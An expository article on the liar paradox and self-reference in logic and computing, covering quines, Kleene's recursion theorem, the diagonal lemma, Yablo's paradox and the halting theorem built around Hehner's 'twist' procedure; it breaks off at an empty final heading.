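# Self-referential procedures and the liar paradox

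## Background: programs, specifications and the liar sentence

The liar paradox is an ancient puzzle about the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then what it says is the case, so it is false. If it is false, then what it says is the case, so it is true.

Computer science has a similar puzzle. Suppose a programmer has a test that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The programmer writes a procedure that applies the test to the procedure itself, loops forever if the result is "it stops", and stops if the result is "it runs forever". Because the test is always correct, the procedure stops only if it runs forever.

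Strachey (1965) published such a procedure in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had explained a proof to him in 1953, but Strachey had forgotten the details and worked out his own version, which took a few lines. He concluded that the test cannot exist. This is the usual conclusion, and teachers often introduce it with the liar paradox. For example, the lecture slides in Princeton University's *Universality and Computability* present the "lying paradox" as the intuition behind the proof. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2020), Eric Hehner, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, goes further and argues that the halting problem is the liar paradox in programming notation. He calls the procedure *twist*.

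If the procedure fails in the same way as the liar sentence, the description of the test contradicts itself, and nothing could fit it, whether a program, a person or an imaginary device. If it fails differently, the test may have a definite right answer every time, and the only problem is that no program can produce all of those answers. Telling these two cases apart requires some terminology.

### Programs and their texts

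A program is a string of symbols. One short example in the textbook chapter *Code as data, data as code* (2019) has 107 symbols, including spaces and line breaks, or 749 bits at 7 bits per symbol. Another program can take those bits as input, just as it could take a photograph or a list of names. Compilers, for example, take programs as input.

A program's text is different from its execution, but people conflate the two in everyday speech. Hehner (1999), in *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness*, objects to asking whether a program terminates. He replies that a program is text on a page, so of course it terminates, and only its execution may go on forever. Lecture notes from the University of Washington distinguish the two by writing P for the program that runs and code(P) for its text.

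The distinction between code(P) and the execution of P matters because a text can be easy to inspect while its execution is hard to predict. We can count the letters in code(P) without knowing what P does. Renaming every variable in P changes the text but leaves the behaviour the same. When a procedure P "looks at itself", it can read code(P), but the question is about the execution of P.

An execution *halts* if it ends after a finite number of steps, and a program halts if its execution does. Hehner gives two examples. The procedure *stop* has an empty body and halts at once. The procedure *go* only calls itself, so it never halts. A program can also run forever without repeating itself, such as one that prints the digits of pi one after another.

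A *decider* for a class of yes-or-no questions is a program that always halts and answers every question in the class correctly. A decider for "is this number even?" is easy to write. The obvious way to test whether a program halts is to run it and print "yes" if it ends. This gives only a *partial decider*, a program that is right whenever it answers but may fail to answer. On *go*, it runs forever. Adding a time limit does not solve the problem, because a program still running after a million steps might halt on the next step or never halt.

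A *halting oracle* is an assumed device that correctly reports, for every program in a given class, whether that program halts. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describe an oracle as "a magical subroutine". Assuming one lets us ask what would follow from having the right answers, without first explaining how a program could find them. A definition of the oracle should state the class, because a program that consults the oracle may fall outside it.

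Results about halting usually concern *Turing-complete* languages, whose programs can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine, Turing's 1936 model of mechanical calculation, has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions that determines what to write, which way to move and what to do next. Python and Pascal are both Turing-complete, ignoring memory limits. Programmers can write an interpreter for either language in the other, which is why textbooks treat the existence of a decider as independent of the language.

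### What a specification demands

A *specification* is a statement of what a procedure must return or do, as opposed to the code that does it. In a lecture from his course *Formal Methods of Software Design*, Hehner gives the example of shopping for a table that must be wooden, brown and between 70 and 80 cm high. Every table in the shop either fits that description or does not. Similarly, MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading for a programming course, treats a specification as a test that each candidate program passes or fails. A program satisfies the specification when the specification permits everything the program does. Ernst warns students in a University of Washington lecture that "this program is correct" means nothing on its own, because it omits the specification that the program is supposed to satisfy.

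Much of what follows depends on how many results a specification allows. No number satisfies a request for a number above 5 and below 3, although each half of the request can be satisfied alone. Such a specification is *inconsistent*, and some writers, including Hehner, also call it overdetermined. A request for a number above 5 is *underdetermined* because more than one number satisfies it, such as 6 and 700.

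Underdetermined specifications are common and mostly harmless. In an example from MIT, a procedure must find a given value in a list and return a position where it occurs. If the value occurs twice, a program that returns the earliest position satisfies the specification, and so does one that returns the latest. Both programs are deterministic, and the specification leaves the choice between them to the programmer.

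A specification can be impossible to satisfy for only some inputs. One of the specifications in Hehner's lecture requires that a variable x start at zero or more and that another variable y end at zero. If x starts at 3, the computer can satisfy the specification by setting y to zero. If x starts at −3, nothing the computer does can satisfy it, because the requirement on x has already failed. Hehner therefore calls a specification *implementable* only if every possible input has at least one satisfactory output. Many successful examples don't show that a specification meets this standard. A halting test, for instance, gives unremarkable answers about *stop* and *go*, and the inconsistency appears only when someone applies it to a procedure built to contradict it.

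### Functions that no program computes

A specification that allows exactly one output for each input defines a *function*. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and it need not come with a method for finding the output. It is *computable* if some program, given any input, halts with the right output. *Code as data, data as code* calls the existence of such a program "a separate fact" that has to be established.

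Some functions cannot be computed by any program. The companion chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) explains that this is because there are more functions than programs. Programs are finite texts, so one can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. An argument that goes back to Georg Cantor shows that no such list can include every function that assigns a yes or a no to each text. Most of these functions therefore have no program.

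The Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is a concrete example of an uncomputable function. Its value at n is the largest number of strokes printed by any n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. For n = 1 the value is 1. For n = 2, 3, 4 and 5 it is 4, 6, 13 and 4098, according to *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. A largest number always exists because there are only finitely many machines of each size (up to relabelling their states). Yet Radó proved that no Turing machine computes the function, because it eventually outgrows every function that a Turing machine can compute.

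Under the letter of Hehner's definition, the Busy Beaver specification is implementable because every input has a satisfactory output, yet no program satisfies it. So if no program can satisfy a specification, the specification may rule out every result, or it may define a result for every input that programs cannot always compute. Textbooks treat halting as the second case, like the Busy Beaver. They define a function with value 1 if a given machine halts on a given input and 0 otherwise, then prove that the function is uncomputable. Hehner instead holds that the halting specification rules out every result, like a specification for a number above 5 and below 3.

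### The liar sentence

Historians often credit the liar paradox to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. In the better-known story, Epimenides, himself a Cretan, declares that all Cretans are liars. Hehner points out that if even one other Cretan tells the truth, this statement is false and no contradiction follows. A proper *liar sentence* has to be about itself alone.

Call the sentence L. Since L says that L is false, Hehner writes it as an equation:

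L = (L = false)

The equation L = (L = false) has no solution when L must be either true or false. If L is true, the right-hand side becomes "true = false", which is false, so the two sides differ. If L is false, the right-hand side becomes "false = false", which is true, so the sides differ again. As a specification of L, the equation is therefore inconsistent.

Self-reference alone does not produce a paradox. "This sentence contains four words" is about itself and is false, since it contains five. The *truth-teller*, "This sentence is true", is also about itself and produces no contradiction.

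Denying that every sentence is true or false resolves the paradox for L, "This sentence is false", but not for the variant "This sentence is not true". If L is neither true nor false, like a question or a piece of nonsense, then it is not false, so what it says is not the case and nothing forces it to be true. But if the variant is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is exactly what it says, so it is true after all. Because "not true" covers both false sentences and any that are neither true nor false, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) treats the two forms separately and builds its formal argument on "not true".

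Both forms rely on a principle so ordinary that it is easy to miss. "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. In general, for any sentence A,

Tr⌜A⌝ ↔ A

where Tr means "is true" and the corner marks turn the sentence into a name for itself, much as code(P) stands to P. This is the *T-schema*, which logicians trace to Alfred Tarski's work of the 1930s. It combines two rules. *Release* leads from "A is true" to A, and *capture* leads from A to "A is true". Most notions obey at most one of them. What somebody knows is the case, so knowledge releases, but plenty is the case that nobody knows.

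Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not true". The contradiction takes four steps, and a fifth makes it a disaster:

1. Either L is true or L is not true. This is the law of excluded middle.
2. Suppose L is true. Release gives L, and L amounts to "L is not true". So L is both true and not true.
3. Suppose L is not true. That amounts to L itself, and capture gives "L is true". So L is again both true and not true.
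4. The contradiction follows in either case, so it follows outright.
5. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence whatever, a rule called *explosion*. So 1 = 0, and anything else you like.

Blocking the argument requires rejecting something on this list or the existence of L. Giving up explosion stops the contradiction at step 4 from implying every other sentence, but does not remove the contradiction. Giving up excluded middle removes step 1, but a contradiction still follows. Suppose again that L is true. Release then gives "L is not true", which contradicts the supposition, so L is not true, and this time the conclusion depends on no supposition. But "L is not true" is equivalent to L, so capture gives "L is true", which contradicts that conclusion. In place of excluded middle, this derivation needs only the rule that a supposition leading to a contradiction must be false.

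### Paradox and proof by contradiction

A *paradox* is a piece of apparently sound reasoning that leads from apparently true assumptions to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) takes this definition from the philosopher W. V. Quine. The word "apparently" matters because many arguments end in contradiction without being paradoxes. For example, we can prove that there is no largest whole number by supposing there is one and adding 1 to it, which gives a larger number. Nobody was committed to the supposition, so the contradiction simply refutes it.

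The liar argument relies on excluded middle and the T-schema, which most people took for granted before they met the liar sentence, so it has no supposition made only for the argument that can simply be dropped. Strachey's argument looks more like the one about the largest number. He supposes that the test exists, derives a contradiction and drops the supposition. On the usual view, this settles the question. Hehner objects that the argument stops too early, because the contradiction comes from what the test has to report, whether or not a program does the reporting.

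"Undecidable" has two meanings. In computing, a problem is undecidable if no decider exists for it, where a "problem" is an infinite family of questions, such as "does program p halt?" for every p. A single yes-or-no question with a right answer is never undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. In logic, people also call a single statement undecidable when a given theory can neither prove nor refute it, as with Gödel's sentence, though "independent" is the clearer word. Independence is relative to a theory, so a stronger theory may well prove the statement, but no choice of theory will produce a decider for an undecidable problem.

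## Making a sentence or a procedure refer to itself

The liar sentence and Strachey's procedure must both refer to themselves to produce a contradiction. A sentence or procedure can refer to itself by name, through a chain of other sentences or procedures that leads back to it, or by reconstructing its own text.

### Names and cycles

The simplest method is a name. In English, "this sentence" serves as one, and so does a label. If line 12 of a list reads "Sentence 12 has five words", the sentence is about itself and is true. In code, a procedure can call itself by the name in its own definition, which programmers call recursion:

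```
def factorial(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

This procedure multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to n. It halts because each call passes on a smaller number until the number reaches 0. Hehner's *go* also calls itself by name, but nothing gets smaller from one call to the next. His *twist* also refers to itself by name.

A sentence or procedure can also refer to itself indirectly, through another one. In the postcard paradox, the front of a card reads "The sentence on the back is true" and the back reads "The sentence on the front is false". If the front is true, then the back is true, so the front is false. If the front is false, then the back is false, so the front is true. People often credit the puzzle to Philip Jourdain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it has also been credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry, and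 that John Buridan gave an example with the same structure in the 14th century.

The same pattern in code is routine:

```
def even(n):
    return True if n == 0 else odd(n - 1)

def odd(n):
    return False if n == 0 else even(n - 1)
```

Neither procedure mentions itself, but even(4) leads to calls to odd(3), even(2), odd(1) and even(0), which returns True. A rule against procedures that call themselves directly would allow this pair, just as a rule against sentences that mention themselves would allow the postcard.

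Logicians draw such cases as a graph, with an arrow from each item to every item it refers to. The liar sentence is a single point with an arrow back to itself. The postcard is two points, each with an arrow to the other.

### Quine's sentence

Some philosophers have tried to dismiss the liar sentence by arguing that "this sentence" refers to nothing. Quine (1976) explains their reasoning in *The Ways of Paradox*. If the phrase refers to a sentence, we should be able to replace it with a quotation of that sentence. The result is "'This sentence is false' is false", which is about the shorter sentence inside the inner quotation marks. It isn't about itself, so no paradox follows.

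Quine replied by building a liar sentence without the phrase "this sentence". His sentence consists of the words "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation" written twice, first in quotation marks and then without them. The quoted phrase is the subject, and the sentence claims that putting this phrase after its own quotation produces a falsehood. But doing so produces the very sentence that makes the claim, so the sentence is true if and only if it is false.

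The doubling works just as well with a harmless property in place of falsehood:

"Contains eighteen words when appended to its own quotation" contains eighteen words when appended to its own quotation.

This sentence is also about itself, and it is true.

### Programs that print their own text

A *quine* is a program that prints its own text without opening the file that holds it. Douglas Hofstadter popularised the name in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Quines can be written, although it may seem at first that the program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on forever.

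CS 70's course notes *Self-Reference and Computability* (2026) solve this problem with instructions in English. Suppose the instruction is "Print out the following sentence:", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Anyone who follows it prints one line, but the instruction has two. Changing the wording to "print out the following sentence twice" produces two lines, but the second lacks its quotation marks. Adding "the second time in quotes" to both lines makes the output match the instruction.

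A Python version takes two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string under the name s. Inside the string, %r marks a gap to fill with a quoted string, \n stands for a line break, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The expression s % s on the second line fills the gap in s with a quotation of s itself, which produces the text of both lines.

Quine's sentence and the Python program have the same two parts, a template and a quotation of that template:

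| | Quine's sentence | Python program |
|---|---|---|
| Template | the nine words | the program's text, with a gap where the string goes |
| Quotation of the template | the same words in quotation marks | the string on the first line |
| How they combine | "appended to its own quotation" | s % s |
| What happens to the result | the sentence calls it false | the program prints it |

The regress never starts because the quotation covers only the template and not the whole text. Combining the two parts rebuilds the rest.

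Once a program has its own text, it can do other things with it besides printing. This one measures it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

It prints 67, which is the number of characters in the program, counting the two line breaks between its lines.

### The recursion theorem

Python is not special here. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same construction works in every ordinary programming language, a result now called his *second recursion theorem*. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it in terms of programs. For every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program p* that takes one input, such that for every input d

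p*(d) = p(p*, d)

On the right-hand side, p* stands for the program's text, which p receives as its first input. The equals sign means that both sides give the same result or that both run forever. A programmer can write any program as if it had its own text available, and the theorem guarantees that a program with that behaviour exists.

The proof needs one tool, which Jones calls a program specialiser. It takes the text of a two-input program q and a value v, and returns spec(q, v), the text of a one-input program that behaves like q with its first input fixed at v. To do this, the specialiser only has to delete the first variable from the list of inputs and add a line that sets that variable to v.

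1. Given p, write a two-input program t with t(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d).
2. Let p* be spec(t, t).
3. Run p* on an input d. Since p* is t with its first input fixed at t, p*(d) = t(t, d).
4. By the definition of t, t(t, d) = p(spec(t, t), d).
5. But spec(t, t) is p*. So p*(d) = p(p*, d).

Here t is the template, and spec(t, t) is the template with a quotation of itself inserted. If p ignores d and returns its first input, then p* returns its own text. If p returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise, then p* returns 1 when given its own text and 0 for any other input.

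### The diagonal lemma

Logic has a matching result for sentences of arithmetic. These sentences are about numbers, so one can refer to another only if the other has a number. Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number. ⌜A⌝ now stands for the code number of A.

The *diagonal lemma* concerns any theory that contains enough arithmetic. For every formula α(x) with one free variable x, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

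G ↔ α(⌜G⌝)

So G is equivalent to the claim that G itself has the property α. If α means "is not true", then G is the liar sentence L from the argument with the T-schema.

To prove the lemma, let sub(n, n) be the code number of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula whose code number is n. The steps then match those of the recursion theorem:

| Step | Programs | Sentences |
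|---|---|---|
| Start with | a program p(q, d) | a formula α(x) |
| Put a text into itself | spec(q, q) | sub(n, n) |
| Build the template | t(q, d) = p(spec(q, q), d) | β(n) = α(sub(n, n)) |
| Put the template into itself | p* = spec(t, t) | G = β(⌜β⌝) |
| Result | p*(d) = p(p*, d) | G ↔ α(⌜G⌝) |

The last line holds for sentences because β(⌜β⌝) amounts to α(sub(⌜β⌝, ⌜β⌝)), and sub(⌜β⌝, ⌜β⌝) is the code number of β(⌜β⌝), which is G.

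In the logical version, the language of arithmetic has no symbol for sub, so the theory also has to define it with a formula and prove that the formula gives the right number in each case. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2026) treats this as a separate assumption that has to be justified in each application.

The two results also date from about the same time. Gaifman (2004) dates the first statement of the lemma to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. According to *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), Kleene later recalled finding his theorem before July 1935 by translating a fixed-point theorem from the lambda calculus, an early notation for functions.

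Both results produce a text that is equivalent to its own transformation but not identical to it. The theory proves G and α(⌜G⌝) equivalent, though they are different strings of symbols. A variant of Kleene's theorem shows that for every computable function f from program texts to program texts, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Higuchi numbers all programs and lets f(n) = n + 1. The theorem then implies that two neighbouring programs in the list behave identically, even though no number equals its successor.

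### Why banning "this" or recursion does not help

Banning the word "this" would not rule out Quine's sentence. That sentence contains "its", but the word works as it does in "every dog chases its tail", referring to whichever phrase is under discussion. Serény's *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* shows how to build an English sentence that attributes any chosen property to itself without "this", using only names of phrases and the substitution of a name for a variable. To prevent such sentences, a language would have to give up either quotation or substitution. Arithmetic has neither built in, but the diagonal lemma recovers both from code numbers.

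A ban on recursion fails for a similar reason. Kleene's proof contains no recursive call. Following Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum, Jones carries out the whole construction in the language TINY. Its programs can only assign values to variables and take lists apart or join them. TINY has no loops or tests, but a TINY program can still rebuild its own text.

A language without recursive calls can still express recursion if it is rich enough to include an interpreter, a program that runs other programs from their texts. Let p(q, 0) = 1, and for n > 0 let p(q, n) be n times the result of running q on n − 1. Although p never calls itself, the recursion theorem gives a program p* with p*(n) = n × p*(n − 1), which computes the factorial. Turing machines have no recursive calls and can compute factorials in this way.

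Running a self-referential procedure can be slow. In an experiment Jones describes, Amtoft and colleagues found that computing the factorial of n this way took exponential time, because the interpreter was interpreting itself n levels deep. They reduced the time to linear by adding to the language a constant whose value is the text of the running program.

*Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* traces self-reference to functions that can be applied to their own names. Programs are an example, because they act on texts and a program's name is a text. This property is more basic than any keyword that lets a program refer to itself.

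Self-reference alone does not make the halting problem undecidable. TINY programs can refer to themselves, but they all halt, so a decider for halting in TINY can answer "yes" every time.

### The diagonal table

All these constructions put something into itself and then change the result. F. William Lawvere gave the general form in 1969 using category theory, a theory of structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003) restates it with ordinary sets and functions.

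Imagine a table whose rows and columns have the same labels. E(a, x) is the entry in row a and column x, so each row is a function of x. Suppose that the rows include every function from the labels to the possible entries. Then every operation g on the entries has a fixed point, meaning a value that g leaves unchanged. The proof takes three steps:

1. Go down the diagonal, where row and column have the same label, and apply g to each entry. This defines a function h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
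2. The rows include every function, so h is one of them. Call it row a. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. Look at column a. There E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so g leaves E(a, a) unchanged.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, point out that the argument depends on describing one function in two ways, by its definition and by its place in the table. The entry at (a, a) has to satisfy both descriptions.

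The theorem is most often useful in reverse. If g has no fixed point, then h cannot be a row. Take a table of zeros and ones and let g swap them:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Swapped diagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, and swapping each entry gives 1, 0, 1. That row isn't in the table, because it differs from row 0 in column 0, row 1 in column 1 and row 2 in column 2. Adding it as row 3 doesn't help, because the table then needs a column 3, and the diagonal gains a new entry to swap.

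With three rows and eight possible functions, counting alone shows that some are missing. The diagonal method also works when the table is infinite.

Higuchi proves that in ordinary set theory, a complete table of all functions exists only when there is exactly one possible entry, because with two or more, every entry can be changed to a different one. The fixed points in the recursion theorem come from a table that has to include only the functions that programs can compute. In Yanofsky's version, the changed diagonal is itself computable, so it is one of the rows, and the fixed point exists.

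Let p(q, d) run the program q on d and return 1 minus the result, which swaps 0 and 1. The recursion theorem then provides a program p* with p*(d) = 1 − p*(d). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, but it still holds, because p* never returns a value and both sides are undefined. When p* runs on d, it first runs itself on d, which starts another run, and so on. A halting oracle can't avoid a contradiction by running forever, because it must always return an answer.

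### Cantor, Russell and Grelling

Three famous results follow from the table by letting g swap "yes" and "no".

*Cantor's theorem.* A set always has more subsets than members. Suppose each member a of a set is matched with a subset of that set, and a table has "yes" at (a, x) if x belongs to the subset matched with a. The swapped diagonal is the subset of all x that don't belong to the subsets matched with them, and no member is matched with it.

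In Russell's paradox, the labels are sets, and the entry at (a, x) is "yes" if x is a member of a. The swapped diagonal picks out the sets that are not members of themselves, and no set has exactly those members.

In Grelling's paradox, the labels are adjectives, and the entry at (a, x) is "yes" if a is true of x. "Short" is true of itself, and "German" is not. The swapped diagonal has "yes" for exactly the adjectives that are not true of themselves, which Kurt Grelling called "heterological" in 1908. By the theorem, no adjective can be true of exactly these adjectives, yet "heterological" seems to be, by definition.

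The calculation is the same each time, but the missing row is much harder to accept in some cases than in others. Quine compares "heterological" with a village barber who shaves all and only the men there who do not shave themselves. Such a barber would shave himself if and only if he did not, so the village has no such barber, which is easy to accept. "Heterological" and the liar sentence leave no comparable assumption to drop. The contradiction for "heterological" comes from the T-schema's counterpart for adjectives, by which "red", for example, is true of a thing exactly when the thing is red. Quine calls a paradox of this kind an *antinomy*, because escaping it means revising a way of reasoning that everyone trusted.

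Russell's paradox is also an antinomy for Quine, since it refutes the natural idea that every condition determines a class. Yanofsky sees less of a difference between antinomies and other paradoxes. He thinks there are only limitations, and a paradox shows what happens when somebody ignores one. He remarks that people simply find a nonexistent set more disturbing than a nonexistent village, such as the one in the barber paradox.

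### Self-reference without paradox

Stephen Yablo, a philosopher then at the University of Michigan, gives "For the last time, stop that racket!" as an everyday example of harmless self-reference. The order refers to itself but is still clear.

The harmless cases in this section are harmless for different reasons. "This sentence has five words" is about its own text, which doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. The program that prints 67 likewise depends only on its text. The factorial procedure depends on its own results, but only for smaller numbers.

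The liar sentence has neither protection, because its truth value must equal its own negation, and negation has no fixed point among true and false. We can therefore check a suspicious sentence or procedure by asking which of its own properties it depends on and what operation it applies to them.

### Yablo's sequence

Is self-reference at least necessary for a paradox like the liar? In a finite collection of sentences, some cycle of reference is necessary, as *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) notes. Without one, we can start with the sentences that refer to no others, settle their truth values, and work upwards. Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference* (1993), argues that infinite collections are different. He imagines an endless list of sentences:

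S₁: for all k > 1, Sₖ is untrue.
S₂: for all k > 2, Sₖ is untrue.
S₃: for all k > 3, Sₖ is untrue.
The sequence continues in this way without end.

Each sentence is only about later ones, so none refers to itself, even indirectly. Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, including Sₙ₊₁. But every sentence after Sₙ₊₁ is untrue too, which is all Sₙ₊₁ claims, so Sₙ₊₁ is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the list is true. But then every sentence after S₁ is untrue, so S₁ is true, which is another contradiction.

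The argument works only if the list is endless. If it stopped at S₁₀₀, that sentence would be true by default because nothing follows it, and the other 99 would be false.

Graham Priest replied in 1997 that Yablo's paradox contains a hidden circularity. Nobody can write out infinitely many sentences, so we describe them all with one formula containing a variable. Priest argues that this formula amounts to "no number greater than x satisfies this predicate", which refers to itself in the same way as the liar. Similarly, a programmer would write the sentences as a single procedure Y(n) that calls itself by name to check Y(n + 1), Y(n + 2) and so on.

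The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* accepts that Priest's circle exists but doubts that it explains anything. In arithmetic, every predicate with one variable is a fixed point in Priest's sense, and most of them cause no trouble. The article also describes a version by Roy Cook that avoids such fixed points. Each of its sentences is an infinitely long conjunction, such as "S₂ is false, and S₃ is false, and so on." Priest had already objected to infinite methods of this kind, arguing that finite reasoners can only know about infinitely many cases through a single uniform proof.

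Zhang and Halbach (2016), in *Yablo without Gödel*, also weaken the case for hidden circularity in Yablo's paradox. They derive the contradiction without the diagonal lemma or the recursion theorem, using only a principle like the T-schema and an ordering in which every item has a later one. According to *Yablo's paradox and forcing* (2021), the sentence Sₙ mentions the number n, its own index, and whether this counts as self-reference depends on whether mentioning a thing's name counts as mentioning the thing.

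Jeffrey Ketland showed in 2005 that the infinite list of sentences does not produce a contradiction in standard first-order arithmetic, even with a general principle about when the formula holds of a number. Deriving "every Sₙ is untrue" from separate proofs of "Sₙ is untrue" for each n requires either a single general statement covering the whole list or a rule that allows infinitely many premises.

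Yablo's sequence is better read as having no cycles between its sentences, although any finite description of it introduces a cycle in the description. Tracing what refers to what in a specification and finding no cycle therefore rules out this kind of paradox for finitely many separate sentences, but not for an infinite family of sentences generated by a rule. Logicians conjecture that every paradoxical pattern of reference contains either a cycle or a structure like Yablo's, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have confirmed this only for some classes of infinite graphs.

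## Building a procedure that contradicts a halting oracle, and matching it with the liar

The recursion theorem lets a programmer write a program that returns the opposite of its own output, but such a program runs forever. Running forever doesn't avoid a contradiction for *twist*, because *twist* reverses a report about whether it halts, and that report must be correct in either case. Hehner builds *twist* in stages, which helps show what the contradiction depends on.

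### Three versions of twist

The first version, in Pascal, contains a condition in plain English:

```
procedure twist;
begin
  if (execution of twist terminates) then twist
end
```

To finish the procedure, a programmer has to replace the words in brackets with *true* or *false*, whichever is correct. If the programmer writes *true*, *twist* keeps calling itself and never stops, so the correct word was *false*. If the programmer writes *false*, *twist* stops at once, so the correct word was *true*.

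Let h stand for the missing word. The execution terminates exactly when h is false, and h should be true exactly when the execution terminates. So h = (h = false), which is the equation for the liar sentence and has no solution. This version has no oracle or input, only a blank to be filled with one of two words.

Hehner expects readers to object that one of the words must be right, because the execution either terminates or doesn't. Any finished procedure does one or the other, and *twist* runs forever with *true* in the blank and stops with *false*. But changing the word also changes the procedure it is supposed to describe.

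He then moves the blank outside the procedure. A constant called *halts* should be true if *twist* terminates and false otherwise, and the body of *twist* becomes "if halts then twist". Every line of *twist* is now complete, and only the value of *halts* is missing. Neither definition looks wrong alone, as with the two sides of the postcard.

In the second version, *halts* is a function that takes the name of any procedure without inputs:

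```
function halts (p: string): boolean;
{ true if procedure p terminates, false if it does not }

procedure twist;
begin
  if halts ('twist') then twist
end
```

Hehner assumes a dictionary of definitions in which *halts* can look up a procedure's text by name. If halts('twist') returns true, *twist* calls itself, gets the same answer each time and never terminates, so the answer should have been false. If it returns false, *twist* terminates, so the answer should have been true.

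The parameter gives *halts* a purpose unrelated to *twist*. It also turns one question into an infinite family, and only such a family can be undecidable. Hehner points out that calling the blank in the first version "incomputable" would be odd, because that would imply that one of the two words is right and nobody can work out which. The contradiction itself uses only the value at 'twist', so the parameter adds nothing to it.

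Strachey published essentially this version 55 years before Hehner's paper. His function T takes a routine without inputs, and his routine P tests T[P], jumps back to the test if the result is true, and otherwise returns. Both procedures repeat the test on every round, so they rely on getting the same answer each time. If the first answer were "yes" and the second "no", the procedure would stop after two tests. Textbooks usually avoid this with an infinite loop that doesn't repeat the test.

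The third version is the textbook one. Now *halts* takes a procedure p and an input i, and *twist* has an input of its own:

```
procedure twist (s: string);
begin
  if halts (s, s) then twist (s)
end
```

When *twist* runs on 'twist', it never terminates if halts('twist', 'twist') returns true and stops if halts returns false, so the answer from halts is wrong in both cases.

The second parameter lets *halts* handle procedures with inputs, which most useful procedures have. It also provides another way to produce self-reference. In the second version, the body of *twist* must contain the name 'twist' in quotation marks. In the third, the test mentions only s, and it applies to *twist* when someone passes *twist* as the input. In a table with programs as rows and inputs as columns, the cases where a program receives itself as input lie on the diagonal.

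Hehner says the second parameter adds nothing to the argument, because its value could be any text. He is right if a procedure can name itself, since testing halts('twist', s) would produce the contradiction for every s. In a language without such names, the repeated s makes the procedure self-referential, unless the programmer uses the recursion theorem.

Forbidding people to run programs on their own text would not make halting decidable. CS 70 considers a test that only determines whether a program halts on the input 0. Given a program P and an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its input and runs P on x. The new program halts on 0 exactly when P halts on x, so the restricted test could be used to decide whether any program halts on any input.

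### The halting theorem

The *halting theorem* states that, in any Turing-complete language, no program H does all of the following for every program p and every input x:

- H halts when given p and x.
- H returns "yes" if p halts on x.
- H returns "no" if p does not halt on x.

Let φₑ be the function that program number e computes, which may be undefined for some inputs. As Higuchi states the theorem, no total computable function H with values 0 and 1 has H(e, x) = 1 exactly when φₑ(x) is defined. "Total" means that H gives a value for every input.

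The proof is a *reductio ad absurdum*, or proof by contradiction. It uses five assumptions:

1. *halts* is a program.
2. *halts* always answers, with exactly one of "yes" and "no".
3. *halts* is always right.
4. *twist* can call *halts*.
5. The language has a conditional and a way to loop forever, and it lets a program use its input twice.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Write *twist* so that, on input s, it loops forever if halts(s, s) is "yes" and stops if it is "no". Assumptions 1, 4 and 5 ensure that *twist* is a program. Let t be its text.
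2. By assumption 2, halts(t, t) is either "yes" or "no".
3. If it is "yes", then *twist* loops forever on t. By assumption 3, *twist* halts on t. This is a contradiction.
4. If it is "no", then *twist* stops on t. By assumption 3, *twist* does not halt on t. This is also a contradiction.
5. So the five assumptions cannot all be true. In a Turing-complete language, 5 is true, and 4 is true of any program in the same language. No program therefore satisfies both 2 and 3.

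The course note *Halting Problem* combines the two cases into one chain of equivalences, using H for the test and S for the contrary program. H(S, S) is true if and only if S halts on S, which happens if and only if H(S, S) is false.

The proof needs very little from the programming language. CS208 Logic & Algorithms' *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem* writes it out in formal logic with a handful of operations: returning true, returning false, looping forever, pairing two pieces of data, duplicating an input and choosing between two programs. The contrary program, called *spoiler*, is then a single expression:

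if(duplicate(p), loop(), true())

Here p is the supposed test. The formal version also shows why assumption 2 requires exactly one answer. These axioms allow a program to have several possible outputs for the same input. If p could return both "yes" and "no" about *spoiler*, a "yes" would not guarantee that *spoiler* loops, because *spoiler* might receive the "no" and stop.

TINY, the language without loops, fails assumption 5, so the proof does not apply to it.

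Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, supplied definitions and intermediate lemmas that guided a theorem-proving program to a proof that the halting problem is unsolvable for a version of LISP. Hehner notes that their contrary procedure is *twist* written in LISP. He considers their proof sound but not fully formal, because their logic could not express "for some number of steps" without an upper limit on that number, so part of the reasoning stayed in English.

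#### Which assumption fails

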